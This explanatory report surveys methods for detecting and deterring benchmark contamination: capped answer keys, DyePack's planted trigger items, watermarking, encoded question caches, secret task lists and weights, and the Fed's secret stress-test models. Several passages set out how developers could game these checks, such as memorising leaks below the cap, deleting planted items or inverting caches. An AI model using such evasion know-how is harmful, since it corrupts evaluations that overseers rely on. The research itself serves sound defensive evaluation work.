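Ishida and colleagues tested the alarm by deliberately training open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families on capped benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge, reasoning and code. As training continued, the contaminated models' scores rose above the cap and stayed there. Larger models needed fewer passes through the data to exceed it. The test performed better than several existing checks, including searches for canary strings, which are unique markers that evaluators put in their files to make leaks traceable. These results show that the alarm works when a model has memorised most of a benchmark, but an accidental leak may leave a much weaker trace.

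In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on leaked English questions and tested it in English, Spanish, French, German, Japanese and Thai. They used GSM8K and MMLU-ProX, a multilingual knowledge test. Training on the English questions also raised scores in several of the other languages, and CapBencher detected statistically significant contamination across languages.

The third experiment simulated a private leaderboard that returned only overall scores. An automatic search combined three models in different proportions, submitted each mixture to a capped version of GSM8K and used the scores to choose the next mixtures.

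| Model | Score on capped GSM8K (cap 50%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 40.0% |
| Qwen 2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 41.0% |
| Best mixture found by the search | 56.5% |

Doubling the scores gives estimated original accuracies of 80% to 82% for the three models and an impossible 113% for the mixture. Some of the mixture's gain may be real, because combining models can improve their arithmetic. But better arithmetic could not have raised its score above 50%, because arithmetic can't predict the random choice between adding and subtracting 1. The search had fitted the mixture to those choices without seeing them.

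CapBencher makes this kind of overfitting visible once it has gone far enough, but does not prevent it. The Ladder limits the overfitting by withholding most score changes. An evaluator using CapBencher who still has the true answers can also use the original, uncapped benchmark as a final test.

### Cheating below the cap

A weaker model can gain a lot from leaked answers before it reaches the cap. Suppose a model would honestly score a share s on the original and has memorised the published key for a share m of the items. It gets all the memorised items right, and matches the key on s/L of the others. Its expected capped score is

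m + (1 − m) × s/L

This reaches the cap of 1/L when m = (1 − s)/(L − s). For a model with 60% true accuracy and L = 2, that is 0.4/1.4, or 28.6%. If the model memorises 28% of the items, it scores 49.6%, just under the cap. The evaluator would then estimate its original accuracy at 99%, almost 40 points too high, and the score would not trigger the alarm.

Using more valid answers per question leaves less room below the cap but makes the accuracy estimate noisier. For a model with 60% true accuracy on the 1,319 GSM8K problems, the figures are:

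| Valid answers per question | Cap | Share of items it can memorise before reaching the cap | Standard deviation of its estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary test) | 100% | No alarm | 1.3 points |
| 2 | 50% | 28.6% | 2.5 points |
| 4 | 25% | 11.8% | 3.9 points |
| 10 | 10% | 4.3% | 6.5 points |

Ishida and colleagues address this problem with an optional auditor extension, in which a trusted evaluator has limited access to the true answers. The evaluator could then check how often a model's valid answers match the key. A model that has memorised none of the keys should match half the time. The model that has memorised 28.6% of the items would match about 70% of the time, because its valid answers include all the memorised keys. Checking 100 valid answers would normally be enough to show the difference. However, outsiders again have to trust someone who holds the answers.

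The gap below the cap exists because CapBencher compares every model with a perfect one. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) provides a way to estimate how much this weakens the check. It argues that a finding of no contamination means little unless the auditor also reports how large a leak must be for the check to find it. It cites a study of 25 models in which only 201 of 335 audits reached the right verdict.

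Their formula for the smallest leak that an audit has an 80% chance of detecting, as a share of the benchmark, is about 2.49/(e√m). Here m is the number of items checked, and e is the gap between the model's average results on seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation on unseen items.

The model with 60% accuracy matches the key on all memorised items and 30% of the rest, so e is 0.7/0.458, or 1.53. On 1,000 items, an auditor who knew how the model performed on unseen items could detect a leak of about 5%. With CapBencher's fixed threshold of 527, the leak would have to be about 34% for the same chance of detection. The 5% is a rough guide, since Shihab and colleagues found the formula unreliable for the small samples it often recommended. Auditors also seldom know how a suspect model would perform on unseen items, and CapBencher works without this information.

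A more serious limitation is that the alarm detects knowledge of the published key, not of the true answers. A developer could hire experts to solve the problems and train a model on their solutions. The model would learn every true answer but still score about 50%, because it would choose at random between the valid ones.

The published key could even help a developer do this without experts. If the key is 16, the true answer must be 15 or 17. The developer could let a model attempt the problem many times, keep only solutions that end in 15 or 17, and train on those. This filter would remove most wrong solutions. Ishida and colleagues tested a simpler attack by giving models the key and the randomisation rule and asking for the original answer. The attack did not help in most cases, and it worked less well with lower caps. They also point out that an attacker cannot be sure a recovered answer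 is right, but imperfect answers can still be useful for training.

### Marking the test file

*DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs of training on a test file without capping the whole benchmark. It adds only a few planted items to the file, and is named after the dye packs that banks hide among banknotes to mark stolen money. Each planted item contains a trigger phrase, such as an instruction to trust one's intuition, and the evaluator picks a random option as the keyed answer for that phrase. A model that trains on the file learns to choose this option whenever the phrase appears.

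For each phrase, the evaluator checks whether the option a model chooses most often is the keyed one. With ten options, a clean model has a one-in-ten chance of matching on each phrase, and about a 7 in 10 million chance of matching on at least seven of eight. Cheng and colleagues trained five open models on the marked files for a single pass, and all five matched on at least seven. In an earlier demonstration, one training pass had raised the accuracy of one of these models, Llama-2-7B, on a set of ordinary test questions from 16.1% to 47.5%, which shows how much a brief leak can distort a score.

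DyePack avoids the problem of a weak model cheating without exceeding a cap, because a clean model's chance of matching the planted answers does not depend on its ability. But it publishes the true answers to all the other questions, and a developer who recognises the trigger phrases can delete the planted items before training.

*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) describes a way to put the signal into the wording of the questions. A secret key marks some words as preferred, and a language model rewrites the questions to use them more often. A model that trains on the rewritten questions should pick up a slight preference for the same words, which the owner of the key can look for. Models scored about the same on the original and rewritten questions, even when 80% of the text consisted of preferred words. One small model's accuracy rose from 38% to 42%, but rewriting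 without a watermark had a similar effect. The watermark does not hide any answers, but it is harder to remove than a few planted items because a developer would have to rewrite the whole test.

### A test that models can take but not learn from

Hashmarks and CapBencher both leave the questions readable. In 2023 Bricman considered transforming questions so that people couldn't read them but models still responded normally, though he noted that models might be able to translate them back. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, an ICML 2026 position paper by Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, proposes that evaluators publish benchmarks in a format of this kind, so that models can answer the questions but cannot learn from them.

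When a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, processes a question, it turns each token into sets of numbers and stores some of them in a key-value cache. It can begin an answer using only this cache and one more set of numbers for the last token, but standard training on a text requires the text itself. Under the proposal, the evaluator would therefore publish the cache, the extra numbers and the readable answer, but not the question.

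Al-Lawati and colleagues set three conditions for such a format:

- Recovering the question must be impractical.
- A model must give roughly the same answers as it would to the readable question.
- Developers must be able to convert the published numbers for use with other models.

The third condition is necessary because each model represents text with different numbers. The evaluator would encode the questions with a widely used "anchor" model, and developers would calculate a translation from its numbers to their own model's, which they could reuse for every benchmark encoded with the same anchor. Research on transferring other components between models suggests that translation works best when the models have similar designs. A longer-term alternative would describe each question by its similarity to a few hundred shared sample texts, so that the encoding wouldn't depend on a single anchor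 model.

The files would be large but manageable. A cache for 100,000 tokens takes about 50 gigabytes for one version of Llama 2, but Al-Lawati and colleagues estimate that discarding less useful entries could reduce this to 350 megabytes. On that basis, they estimate that all of MMLU would take about 3.7 gigabytes.

The format would suit single questions with separate answers. It would not work for models that are not Transformers, and it fits poorly with long conversations or agents whose actions change what they see next, so it is unsuitable for tests like BrowseComp. Outsiders also could not read the questions and find mistakes, which OpenAI's reviewers were able to do with SWE-bench Verified. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest publishing checks that compare scores on the readable and encoded versions, but these would not reveal a question that was wrong in both.

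It is also doubtful that the questions would stay hidden. Al-Lawati and colleagues argue that a model's internal numbers lose information, so different texts could produce similar numbers. But *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard Transformers two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same internal state, and it reports recovering exact prompts from such states. Al-Lawati and colleagues also say that known attacks work much less well on newer designs, citing research by Luo and others. But *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) also reports almost complete recovery of inputs from newer models when the attacker has the model's weights. Discarding most of the cache to save space might make exact recovery harder.

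A developer may be able to train on the test without recovering the questions, because the published files include the correct answers and a stored cache from which a model can start answering. The developer could run the model from the cache, measure how far its output is from the correct answer, and adjust the model's weights to reduce the difference. Developers do not normally train on web text this way, so the format should prevent accidental contamination, but it would not stop someone who wanted to train on the test.

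Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest that evaluators who need stronger protection could withhold the anchor model's weights. Developers could then no longer calculate the translation themselves, because the proposed near-term method needs both models' weights. The anchor's owner would have to encode the benchmark for them through a paid or open service. Developers would need this service only once for each model and benchmark, which is less work than a fully private evaluation. However, they would have to trust the owner to encode the questions correctly.

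## Hidden tasks and hidden weights in models of evaluation

Hashed answers, random keys and encoded questions protect items that the evaluator has already chosen, but they don't help if the test covers too few kinds of task. If a benchmark consists of mathematics and coding, a developer can train honestly for those, neglect everything else and still get a high score. Several researchers have used game theory to ask whether an evaluator can discourage narrow training by hiding which kinds of task count, or how much each counts.

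### A game with a hidden list of tasks

In *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), Truong, Wang and colleagues model a game between an evaluator and a developer. A task is anything that gives a model a score, but the paper is mainly about whole kinds of work, such as translating Swahili or summarising contracts. The score is the model's true average performance at that work, so memorising test items doesn't help.

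Each task f has a weight μ(f) that reflects its importance to society, such as how often people need it, and the weights add up to 1. The evaluator wants the model with the highest weighted average score over all tasks, but knows only some of the tasks. The developer may know others, for example from safety tests it runs privately, and there may be some that neither has thought of.

The game has three moves:

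1. The evaluator announces how it will pick tasks and turn the results into a score.
2. The developer chooses the model that it expects to score highest.
3. The evaluator picks the tasks, tests the model and publishes the score.

If the evaluator always uses the same published tasks, only those tasks affect the score. Truong and colleagues prove that no such evaluation can guarantee the best model for society while the evaluator is unaware of some tasks. Their proof adds a missing task that matters a great deal, and assumes that the model that does best on it is one the developer has no reason to choose. This is a worst case, and a published list could still work well if the skills it tests carry over to the tasks it misses.

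In their alternative, the evaluator keeps its list private and draws one task from it at random after the developer has chosen its model. The developer then has to estimate how likely each task is to come up, and does best by maximising its average score weighted by those probabilities. A developer that thinks there is a 5% chance of a Swahili test has a reason to improve its model's Swahili, even if the evaluator never thought of testing it.

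The benefit comes from hiding the list of tasks, and drawing from the list at random would not produce it alone. A developer that knew all 90 tasks would maximise its average score over them, whether the evaluator drew one at random or scored them all. For the same reason, a secret salt that selects a fifth of a published pool gives developers no incentive to train for anything outside the pool. Drawing only a few tasks is useful because every task the evaluator uses reveals part of the list.

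### What the developer has to believe

Truong and colleagues also limit how much society can lose under the random draw. The loss is the difference between the best achievable weighted average and the one that the developer's model achieves. It is at most

4B × TV(μ, π)

where π(f) is the weight that the developer expects task f to have in the draw. B is the largest difference in score that any single task can show between two models, which is at most 100 points on a percentage scale. TV is the total variation distance between society's needs and the developer's expectations. To calculate it, take the difference between μ(f) and π(f) for every task, ignore the signs, add the differences up and halve the total. The result is 0 if needs and expectations match exactly and 1 if they do not overlap at all.

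Suppose society's needs are 50% coding, 30% medical advice and 20% translation, while the developer expects the evaluator to test them in the proportions 60%, 30% and 10%. The total variation distance (TV) is half of 0.1 + 0 + 0.1, or 0.1, so the loss is at most 0.4B. No loss can exceed B, so the bound is uninformative once the distance reaches 0.25. A tighter version of the same argument gives a bound of 2B × TV, or 0.2B in this example.

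The guarantee depends entirely on the developer's beliefs. For the bound to be zero, the developer must expect the evaluator to test exactly what society needs. Truong and colleagues imagine a developer that is very well informed and believes the evaluator is too. But the evaluator in this game is poorly informed, so the scheme works best when the developer overestimates the evaluator's knowledge. A developer that correctly guesses that the evaluator mostly uses English multiple-choice questions will train for those, and keeping the list secret will achieve little.

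### Leakage from round to round

A score based on one task is very noisy, so Truong and colleagues also consider an evaluator that draws k tasks in each round and averages the results. The developer sees which tasks came up and adjusts its expectations towards the evaluator's actual habits. After t rounds it has seen m = kt tasks. If there are |F| possible tasks in total, the loss is at most

4B × m/(m + |F|)

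With 1,000 possible tasks and 50 drawn per round, the developer has seen 100 tasks after two rounds, and the bound is 4B × 100/1,100, or 0.36B. With five tasks per round, the bound is 0.04B. However, the noise in the score shrinks with the square root of k, so drawing five tasks instead of 50 makes scores about three times as noisy. The last column of the table assumes that a model's scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points.

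| Tasks drawn per round | Bound after 2 rounds | Bound after 10 rounds | Standard error of each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04B | 0.19B | 8.9 points |
| 20 | 0.15B | 0.67B | 4.5 points |
| 50 | 0.36B | Uninformative | 2.8 points |

Once the developer has seen about 333 tasks, the bound exceeds B and no longer rules anything out. This happens in the seventh round with 50 tasks per round, or in the 67th with five. The tighter version of the argument would raise the limit to 1,000 tasks.

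These figures assume that the developer starts with exactly the right beliefs and is slow to change them. The proof gives the developer's starting beliefs the weight of 1,000 observed tasks, a condition the theorem does not state. If they had the weight of only 100, ten observed tasks would raise the bound to 0.36B. A developer that learns quickly would therefore need far fewer rounds to work out what the evaluator tends to test.

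Through this leakage, the developer learns what kinds of task to expect. Limiting the developer to a few submissions would not prevent that if the evaluator discloses the tasks. Kaggle and the Netflix Prize had to control a different kind of leakage, in which scores on fixed items gradually reveal the answers.

### A simulated developer and new tasks

Truong and colleagues tested their reasoning on a simulated developer. They started from the results of 48 AI systems on 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A statistical model reduced the differences between the systems to eight underlying skills and estimated how much each question depends on each skill. The developer had a fixed budget to divide among the eight skills. The experiment used 400 questions, and the evaluator knew only the 90 that depended on none of four hidden skills.

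When the evaluator published its questions, the developer trained for the skills they tested, and publishing more questions did not fix this. When the evaluator kept its questions private, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had many sample questions came close to the best possible result for society, but it fell short if it knew about fewer skills or had fewer samples.

The experiment builds in the most doubtful assumption by having the well-informed developer train as though the evaluator might test all eight skills. It can show how a developer with limited data would fare, but it is not evidence about what real developers believe.

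To counter leakage, the researchers propose that the evaluator keep adding tasks it has missed. User complaints could reveal many of them, because the worst failures attract the most complaints. In the model, the evaluator finds one gap per round and moves a share ρ of its test towards tasks of that kind. If these corrections were perfect and ρ were 10%, about 12% of the test's original bias would remain after 20 rounds. Real corrections would overshoot in some places and miss others, so the theory includes an error that never fully disappears.

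Over 200 simulated rounds without corrections, society's loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator drew more tasks per round. With corrections, the loss rose at first and then fell. The total loss was at least 90 times as high under the worst combination of k and ρ as under the best. It was highest when the evaluator revealed many tasks and rarely added any, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks operate by default.

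They also derive a formula for the best number of tasks per round, roughly σ√(ρ|F|) when corrections are fast, where σ is the standard deviation of a model's scores across tasks. The formula is at best a rough guide. At a correction rate of 1% it gave about 10 tasks, while simulated losses were lowest at 3. At 10% it gave about 12, while losses were lowest at 34, although the researchers note that a wide range of values did almost equally well at that rate. The formula also gives little weight to precision. With 1,000 possible tasks, a correction rate of 10% and a standard deviation of 20 points, it yields two tasks per round, which would leave a standard error of 14 points, far too large for a leaderboard.

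Adding tasks is slow. HELM, a Stanford project that runs many benchmarks under common rules, added only about 20 in five years, according to Truong and colleagues, while other researchers produced hundreds a year.

### Hidden weights and the dislike of risk

Even if an evaluator knows every task that matters, developers may concentrate on the easy ones. The evaluator could respond by keeping the weights secret. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces this kind of secrecy to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they did not know which part the exam would cover. *U.S. News*, by contrast, published the weights for its ranking of American law schools, and some schools reduced their full-time intake to raise their students' median test score.

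Secrecy about weights works only on people who dislike risk. Suppose a developer has 100 units of effort to divide between two tasks, and a coin toss will decide which one the evaluator rewards. The payoff is the effort spent on the rewarded task. A risk-neutral developer cares only about the average payoff. A risk-averse developer might value a payoff at its square root, so going from 0 to 50 is worth more than going from 50 to 100.

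| Split of effort | Average payoff | Average square root of the payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 50 | 5.00 |
| 80 and 20 | 50 | 6.71 |
| 50 and 50 | 50 | 7.07 |

The square-root developer splits its effort evenly, while the risk-neutral one is indifferent to the split. If effort on one task produced 10% more, the risk-neutral developer would put everything into that task, but the square-root developer would give it only about 52 of the 100 units. If the evaluator instead announced that both tasks counted equally, even the square-root developer would put everything into the easier one, because there would be no risk.

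The developer in *Strategic Evaluation* is risk-neutral, so it needs a reason other than avoiding risk to train broadly. In the MMLU-Pro simulation the reason is diminishing returns, since the developer's budget allowed it to put one unit into a single skill or 0.71 units into each of two. Real training probably has diminishing returns too, since the first thousand examples of a new kind of task usually teach a model more than the next thousand.

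Ederer and colleagues study an employer who wants a worker to put effort into two tasks. There are two types of worker, each finding a different task easier, and only the worker knows which type they are. The paper proves that if the employer pays in proportion to measured performance at published rates, it cannot get both types to do both tasks, even by offering a choice of contracts. In the version with secret rates, a random draw decides which task earns the full rate and which earns a lower one, and the worker learns the result only after doing the work.

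When the lower rate is zero, the difference in effort between the two tasks is ln(λ)/(rβ), as long as the worker does some of both. Here λ is the difficulty of the harder task relative to the easier one, r is the worker's dislike of risk, and β is the full rate of pay. If λ = 1.2 and β = 1, a worker with r = 1 puts 71% of its effort into the easier task, and a worker with r = 5 puts 54% into it. If r is below about 0.4, the worker ignores the harder task.

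Secret weights have a cost, because the worker bears more risk and demands higher pay for it. Ederer and colleagues find that secrecy is more likely to be worth this cost under four conditions:

- The worker only slightly prefers one task to the other.
- The worker strongly dislikes risk.
- The employer gets much less value from effort on one task than from balanced effort on both.
- The errors in measuring performance are small, or they tend to affect both tasks in the same way.

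Published rates are better if the employer knows which task is easier, because it can pay more for the harder one. They are also better if the two tasks are equally easy, since the worker then has no reason to refuse an even split. The same is true if the worker is nearly indifferent to risk or if the employer gains little from balanced effort.

AI developers may not fit these conditions. A company that gains mainly from being first on a leaderboard could prefer the gamble. Suppose its rivals score 70 on each of two tasks, and a coin toss decides which task counts. By specialising, the company could score 90 on one task and 50 on the other, which gives it an even chance of winning.

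Uncertainty can discourage risk-averse developers from investing. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) analyses a benchmark with published weights and a risk-averse developer whose training runs have unpredictable results. In the simplest case, the best weight for an item is its importance to society multiplied by x/(x + rs), where x is how easily the developer can improve on the item, s is the variance of the results and r is how strongly the developer dislikes risk. If rs equals x, the item should get half the weight that its importance alone would justify. Random weights add uncertainty to every item, so they could make developers invest less overall.

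Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a more complicated published contract could do better than their random one, but argue that it would be hard to describe and understand. An evaluator could more simply announce that each model's score will be its result on its weaker task. That would encourage balance without secrecy or randomness, but only among tasks the evaluator already knows about.

### When publishing the rule works better

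Randomness can also help an evaluator that only passes or fails people. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) shows how random decisions can improve accuracy and efficiency when people can alter the features being judged.

Suppose a pass is worth £1,000 and faking each extra mark costs £60. With a fixed pass mark of 60, anyone with 44 to 59 marks gains by faking their way to 60. Now suppose the chance of passing rises steadily from 0% at 50 marks to 100% at 70. Each faked mark adds five percentage points, worth £50, so nobody fakes any. The evaluator can publish these probabilities because the rule does not depend on a secret. The drawback is that someone who honestly earned 65 marks fails a quarter of the time.

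The result reverses if the £60 pays for lessons that teach the candidate something. Under the fixed pass mark, everyone from 44 upwards would then study and reach a real 60, while under the random rule they would choose not to study. As Truong and colleagues note, earlier research found that the value of randomness depends on how much people respond by gaming and how much by improving. When they mostly improve, publishing the rule directs their effort where the evaluator wants it. Bank regulators face a similar choice over the models in their stress tests.

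*Strategic Evaluation* models developers who never cheat, but secrecy still helps because the evaluator does not know everything that matters. An evaluator should publish its list of what matters if the list is nearly complete and developers can raise their scores only by improving. The case for secrecy is stronger when the list has large gaps or developers can cheat easily.

### Thirteen benchmarks in a simulated market

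These models have one developer and one test. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, October 2026) simulates a whole market over 40 months, with six fictional AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, a news outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. In some runs a language model makes the decisions for the companies, the regulator and the funders, while in others every participant follows fixed rules.

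Each company's AI has six abilities, and each of the 13 benchmarks is a weighted mixture of them. Clinical Reasoning, for example, is 65% knowledge and 20% reasoning. Customer satisfaction depends on the AI's true abilities, weighted by what each customer group needs. For every benchmark, the researchers measured the gap between the published score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs were most like its weights.

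One study compared a market where all the benchmarks were public with one where all were private. The private benchmarks used different weights from the public ones, and the evaluator released their scores only every three months. The private weights were still fairly close to the public weights, with a median cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 would mean identical proportions.

When a language model made the decisions, the gap shrank on ten benchmarks and widened on three:

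| Main ability tested | Gap shrank | Gap widened |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | General Capability, Scientific Reasoning, Advanced Math | None |
| Coding | Coding Evaluation, Hard Coding | None |
| Safety | Safety Evaluation, Adversarial Robustness | None |
| Agentic work (using tools over many steps) | Agentic Tasks, Function Calling | None |
| Communication | Long Context | Instruction Following |
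| Knowledge | None | Clinical Reasoning, Legal Reasoning |

The same three gaps widened in all ten of these runs. Under fixed rules, the gap widened on those three benchmarks and on Adversarial Robustness, and shrank on nine others. The change on Adversarial Robustness was small in both cases.

Clinical Reasoning shows why a gap can widen. Across the 13 benchmarks, reasoning carries more weight than knowledge, so the companies invested more in reasoning. The private version of Clinical Reasoning then moved some weight from knowledge to reasoning. If a company's AI has 70 points for reasoning and 50 for knowledge, moving a fifth of the total weight from knowledge to reasoning raises its score by four points. The AI hasn't changed, so doctors who use it are no more satisfied.

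The result has more to do with changing the weights than with hiding them. In a control version, the evaluator kept the original weights and only made the reporting private. Each gap then widened in 40% to 70% of runs, with no stable pattern. Even when a benchmark is public, the companies never see its exact weights, but start with a rough idea of them and refine it from their scores. The simulation therefore does not compare known weights with unknown ones.

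The study is also weak evidence on whether secrecy changes what companies build. When companies followed fixed rules, 93% to 96% of the change in the gaps came from scoring the same abilities differently, and the abilities barely changed. But those rules did not let companies react to a benchmark being private or shift their priorities between benchmarks. The language model could do both, and its output often mentioned the delay in reporting, but the researchers did not break down its results in the same way.

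Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not as a prediction of a real market. They chose the benchmark weights by hand, and the results are sensitive to such choices. When a test of specialist knowledge was among the opening benchmarks, the gaps for Clinical and Legal Reasoning never widened in the fixed-rule runs. When the researchers counted only the customers who cared most about safety, four of the 13 benchmarks changed direction. The simulation can show that a private test may track users' needs no better than a public one, and how that could happen. An evaluator with a private test could check for this problem by comparing the mix of skills in its private items with the mix it advertises.

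### When a secret metric can work

Drawing on experience with metrics in schools, companies and government, Manheim also supports secrecy only under certain conditions. Participants have to understand the goal but be unable to guess the metric, which is harder when the evaluator's habits are well known. The designers should first try to find ways of gaming the metric themselves, and use secrecy only for weaknesses they cannot easily remove.

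Secrecy is easier to justify when the aim is only to measure, because the evaluator may not need to show participants their results. A government office that tests AI models for its own information could work this way, but a public leaderboard could not. Manheim also warns that the people who run the test may compromise its secrecy, either because their own performance is judged by its results or because participants persuade them to cheat.

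Random weights may be unfair because the draw can favor one specialist over another. Suppose one model scores 90 on coding and 50 on writing, and another scores 50 and 90. If the draw gives coding a weight of 70%, the coding specialist gets 78 and the writing specialist gets 62, although both average 70. A model that scored 70 on each would get 70 whatever the draw. Manheim adds that random weights reflect the true goal less well than deliberately chosen weights, so they weaken both the incentive to game the metric and the incentive to pursue the goal.

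An evaluator can also choose the metric after seeing the results. Participants cannot game a rule that does not exist yet, and the evaluator can drop any measure that somebody has clearly exploited. However, the evaluator could also pick whichever rule favours a friend or confirms what it already believed. Manheim suggests limiting the choice to dropping or reweighting parts of a metric announced in advance, and letting an uninvolved party decide.

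Committing in advance to a random procedure removes even that discretion. Benchmark organizers could announce the components and the date of a public lottery, accept models until the day before, and then draw the weights. Nobody could leak the weights early, because nobody would know them. Developers would still have to wait for the draw to learn their scores, and Manheim notes that delayed feedback motivates people less.

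## The Federal Reserve's bank stress test: disclosing a secret scoring model

The Federal Reserve has tested the largest US banks since the financial crisis of 2007–09, using a scoring rule that it long kept partly secret. In October 2025 it proposed to publish the whole rule and let the public comment on it. The test can cost a bank billions of dollars, and the dispute behind the proposal covers most of the arguments for and against secret scoring.

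### From an imagined recession to a capital requirement

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its shareholders have at stake, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators measure it as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less. Under US rules, government bonds count at zero, most mortgages at half their value and most company loans at full value, according to the Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026).

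The stress test estimates how much capital each bank would lose in a severe recession. The Fed's procedure appears in a staff memo by Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025), *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*:

1. The Fed writes a scenario that sets the path of 28 economic variables. In the 2026 scenario, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026), unemployment peaks at 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%.
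2. The Fed's models project each bank's income, losses and capital under that scenario. Banks with large trading businesses also face a sudden shock to market prices.
3. The Fed takes the largest projected fall in the bank's capital ratio and adds four quarters of planned dividends. The total is the bank's "stress capital buffer", which cannot be lower than 2.5%.
4. The bank must hold this buffer on top of a fixed minimum.

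Suppose a bank starts with capital of 12%, its lowest projected level is 9.5%, and its dividends come to 0.5%. Its buffer is then 3%. If it has $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, it needs $30 billion to fill the buffer, and each further percentage point of projected decline would add $10 billion.

The Fed published the scenario before each test but gave only a broad description of the models. In 2019 it added some equations, a list of the most important variables and illustrations of how the models treat hypothetical loan portfolios. The coefficients, which determine how much a rise in unemployment adds to projected credit card losses, mostly stayed secret. Banks could learn a little about them from the projected losses and revenues the Fed publishes for each bank every June, but one result a year is far less feedback than a Kaggle team gets.

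The Fed's secret model is its best estimate of what each kind of asset would lose in a recession. If the model leaked, the Fed could not replace it with a random number, as it could a salt, without making the test worse.

### Why the Fed kept its models secret

The Fed kept its models secret mainly to prevent gaming. Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, warned in 2016 that "full disclosure would permit firms to game the system" by taking risks the models measured badly. Suppose the Fed's model projects a 4% loss on one type of loan that would really lose 10%, and correctly projects a 6% loss on another. A bank that moves $10 billion from the second type to the first cuts its projected loss by $200 million but raises its real loss by $400 million. Gaming the stress test therefore makes the bank itself more dangerous, whereas gaming an AI benchmark makes the score misleading but leaves the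 AI system no worse.

The other worry was that banks would all rely on the Fed's estimates instead of their own. They might then buy the same assets, and one mistake in the Fed's models would hurt all of them at once. Aiken and colleagues call this a "model monoculture".

### A model of secrecy and caution

Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, weigh the risk that banks may game a disclosed model against the risk that they may avoid useful investments under a secret one for fear of failing. In their model, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, but the regulator's model gives only a rough estimate. The bank always prefers the risky asset, but society benefits only if the asset's crisis value is high enough. A bank that chooses the safe asset always passes the test, while one that chooses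 the risky asset passes only if the regulator's estimate is above a pass mark.

If the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank buys every asset that will pass, including those it knows to be bad. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank buys the risky asset only when

p × u ≥ (1 − p) × c

where p is its chance of passing, u is its gain from the asset and c is the cost of failing. Since good assets are more likely to pass, the bank now has a reason to use what it knows.

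A simplified version of their numerical example shows both effects. The asset's crisis value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and society gains or loses according to how far that value is above or below 0.5. With a pass mark of 0.5, the chance of passing rises steadily from 25% for the worst asset to 75% for the best. The bank always gains 1 from holding the asset. The last two columns compare the benefit to society with what society would get if banks bought exactly the right assets and always passed.

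| Cost of failing | Lowest asset value at which the bank invests, under secrecy | Benefit under secrecy | Benefit under disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 49% | 33% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 0.83 | 40% | 33% |
| 3 | Never invests | 0% | 33% |

Secrecy works best here when the cost of failing is 1, because the bank then invests exactly when society wants it to. At a cost of 3, the bank needs a 75% chance of passing to justify investing. Only the very best asset offers that, so the bank stops investing and disclosure is better.

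The regulator can fix this by making the secret test easier. If it lowers the pass mark to 0.25, the chance of passing ranges from 56% to 94%, and the bank with a failure cost of 3 invests whenever the asset is worth at least 0.5. The benefit rises to 88%. Under disclosure, the benefit in this example cannot exceed 33% at any pass mark. Leitner and Williams prove more generally that a regulator who can set the pass mark freely always does better with full secrecy than with full disclosure.

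Disclosure can work better than secrecy when the regulator must apply one pass mark to very different banks. Suppose half the banks don't care about failing and the other half would never risk it. Under secrecy, the first half buy every risky asset and the second half buy none, so the benefit is at most 17%. Under disclosure, the benefit is still 33%, because every bank can see what will pass. Making the secret test easier would not help, because it would also let the reckless banks take more risk.

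Partial disclosure is sometimes better than full disclosure or complete secrecy. The regulator could promise to announce when its estimate for an asset is very high and otherwise say nothing. A bank could then infer from silence that the asset may fail. But if the regulator announces a pass, the bank will buy the asset regardless of its own information about it. In the published version of their paper, Leitner and Williams (2023) find that some disclosure may be best if banks have a strong appetite for risk or if capital shortfalls are not very costly. In 2020 they also warned that banks could use illustrations like the Fed's hypothetical portfolios as templates, because they would favour investments whose test results they could predict.

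The theorem supports the Fed's old policy less than it first appears to. The Fed applies the same rules to banks with very different businesses, a situation that favours disclosure. Its test has also set a buffer on a sliding scale since 2020, whereas the bank in the theorem's model faces a single pass mark. The model also assumes that the quality of the regulator's estimate is fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that disclosure improves the estimate by letting outsiders find mistakes.

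### The banks' case against secrecy

Banks complained that they could not work out why their requirements changed from year to year. The average projected fall in capital was 2.8 percentage points in 2024 and 1.8 in 2025, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*, and 1.6 in 2026, according to the Levy Economics Institute. For the bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, a one-point change means $10 billion in capital. The institute attributes the decline since 2024 to higher projected revenues, partly because of high long-term interest rates, so outsiders could explain some of the change without seeing the full models.

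Publishing a model may explain a swing in the results but does not reduce it. The Fed separately proposed to reduce the swings by averaging each bank's last two results. Each year, a new result replaces the older of the two at half weight, so if results vary independently, the typical yearly change in the requirement is half as large. But the Levy Economics Institute points out that averaging also delays the response to steadily rising risks.

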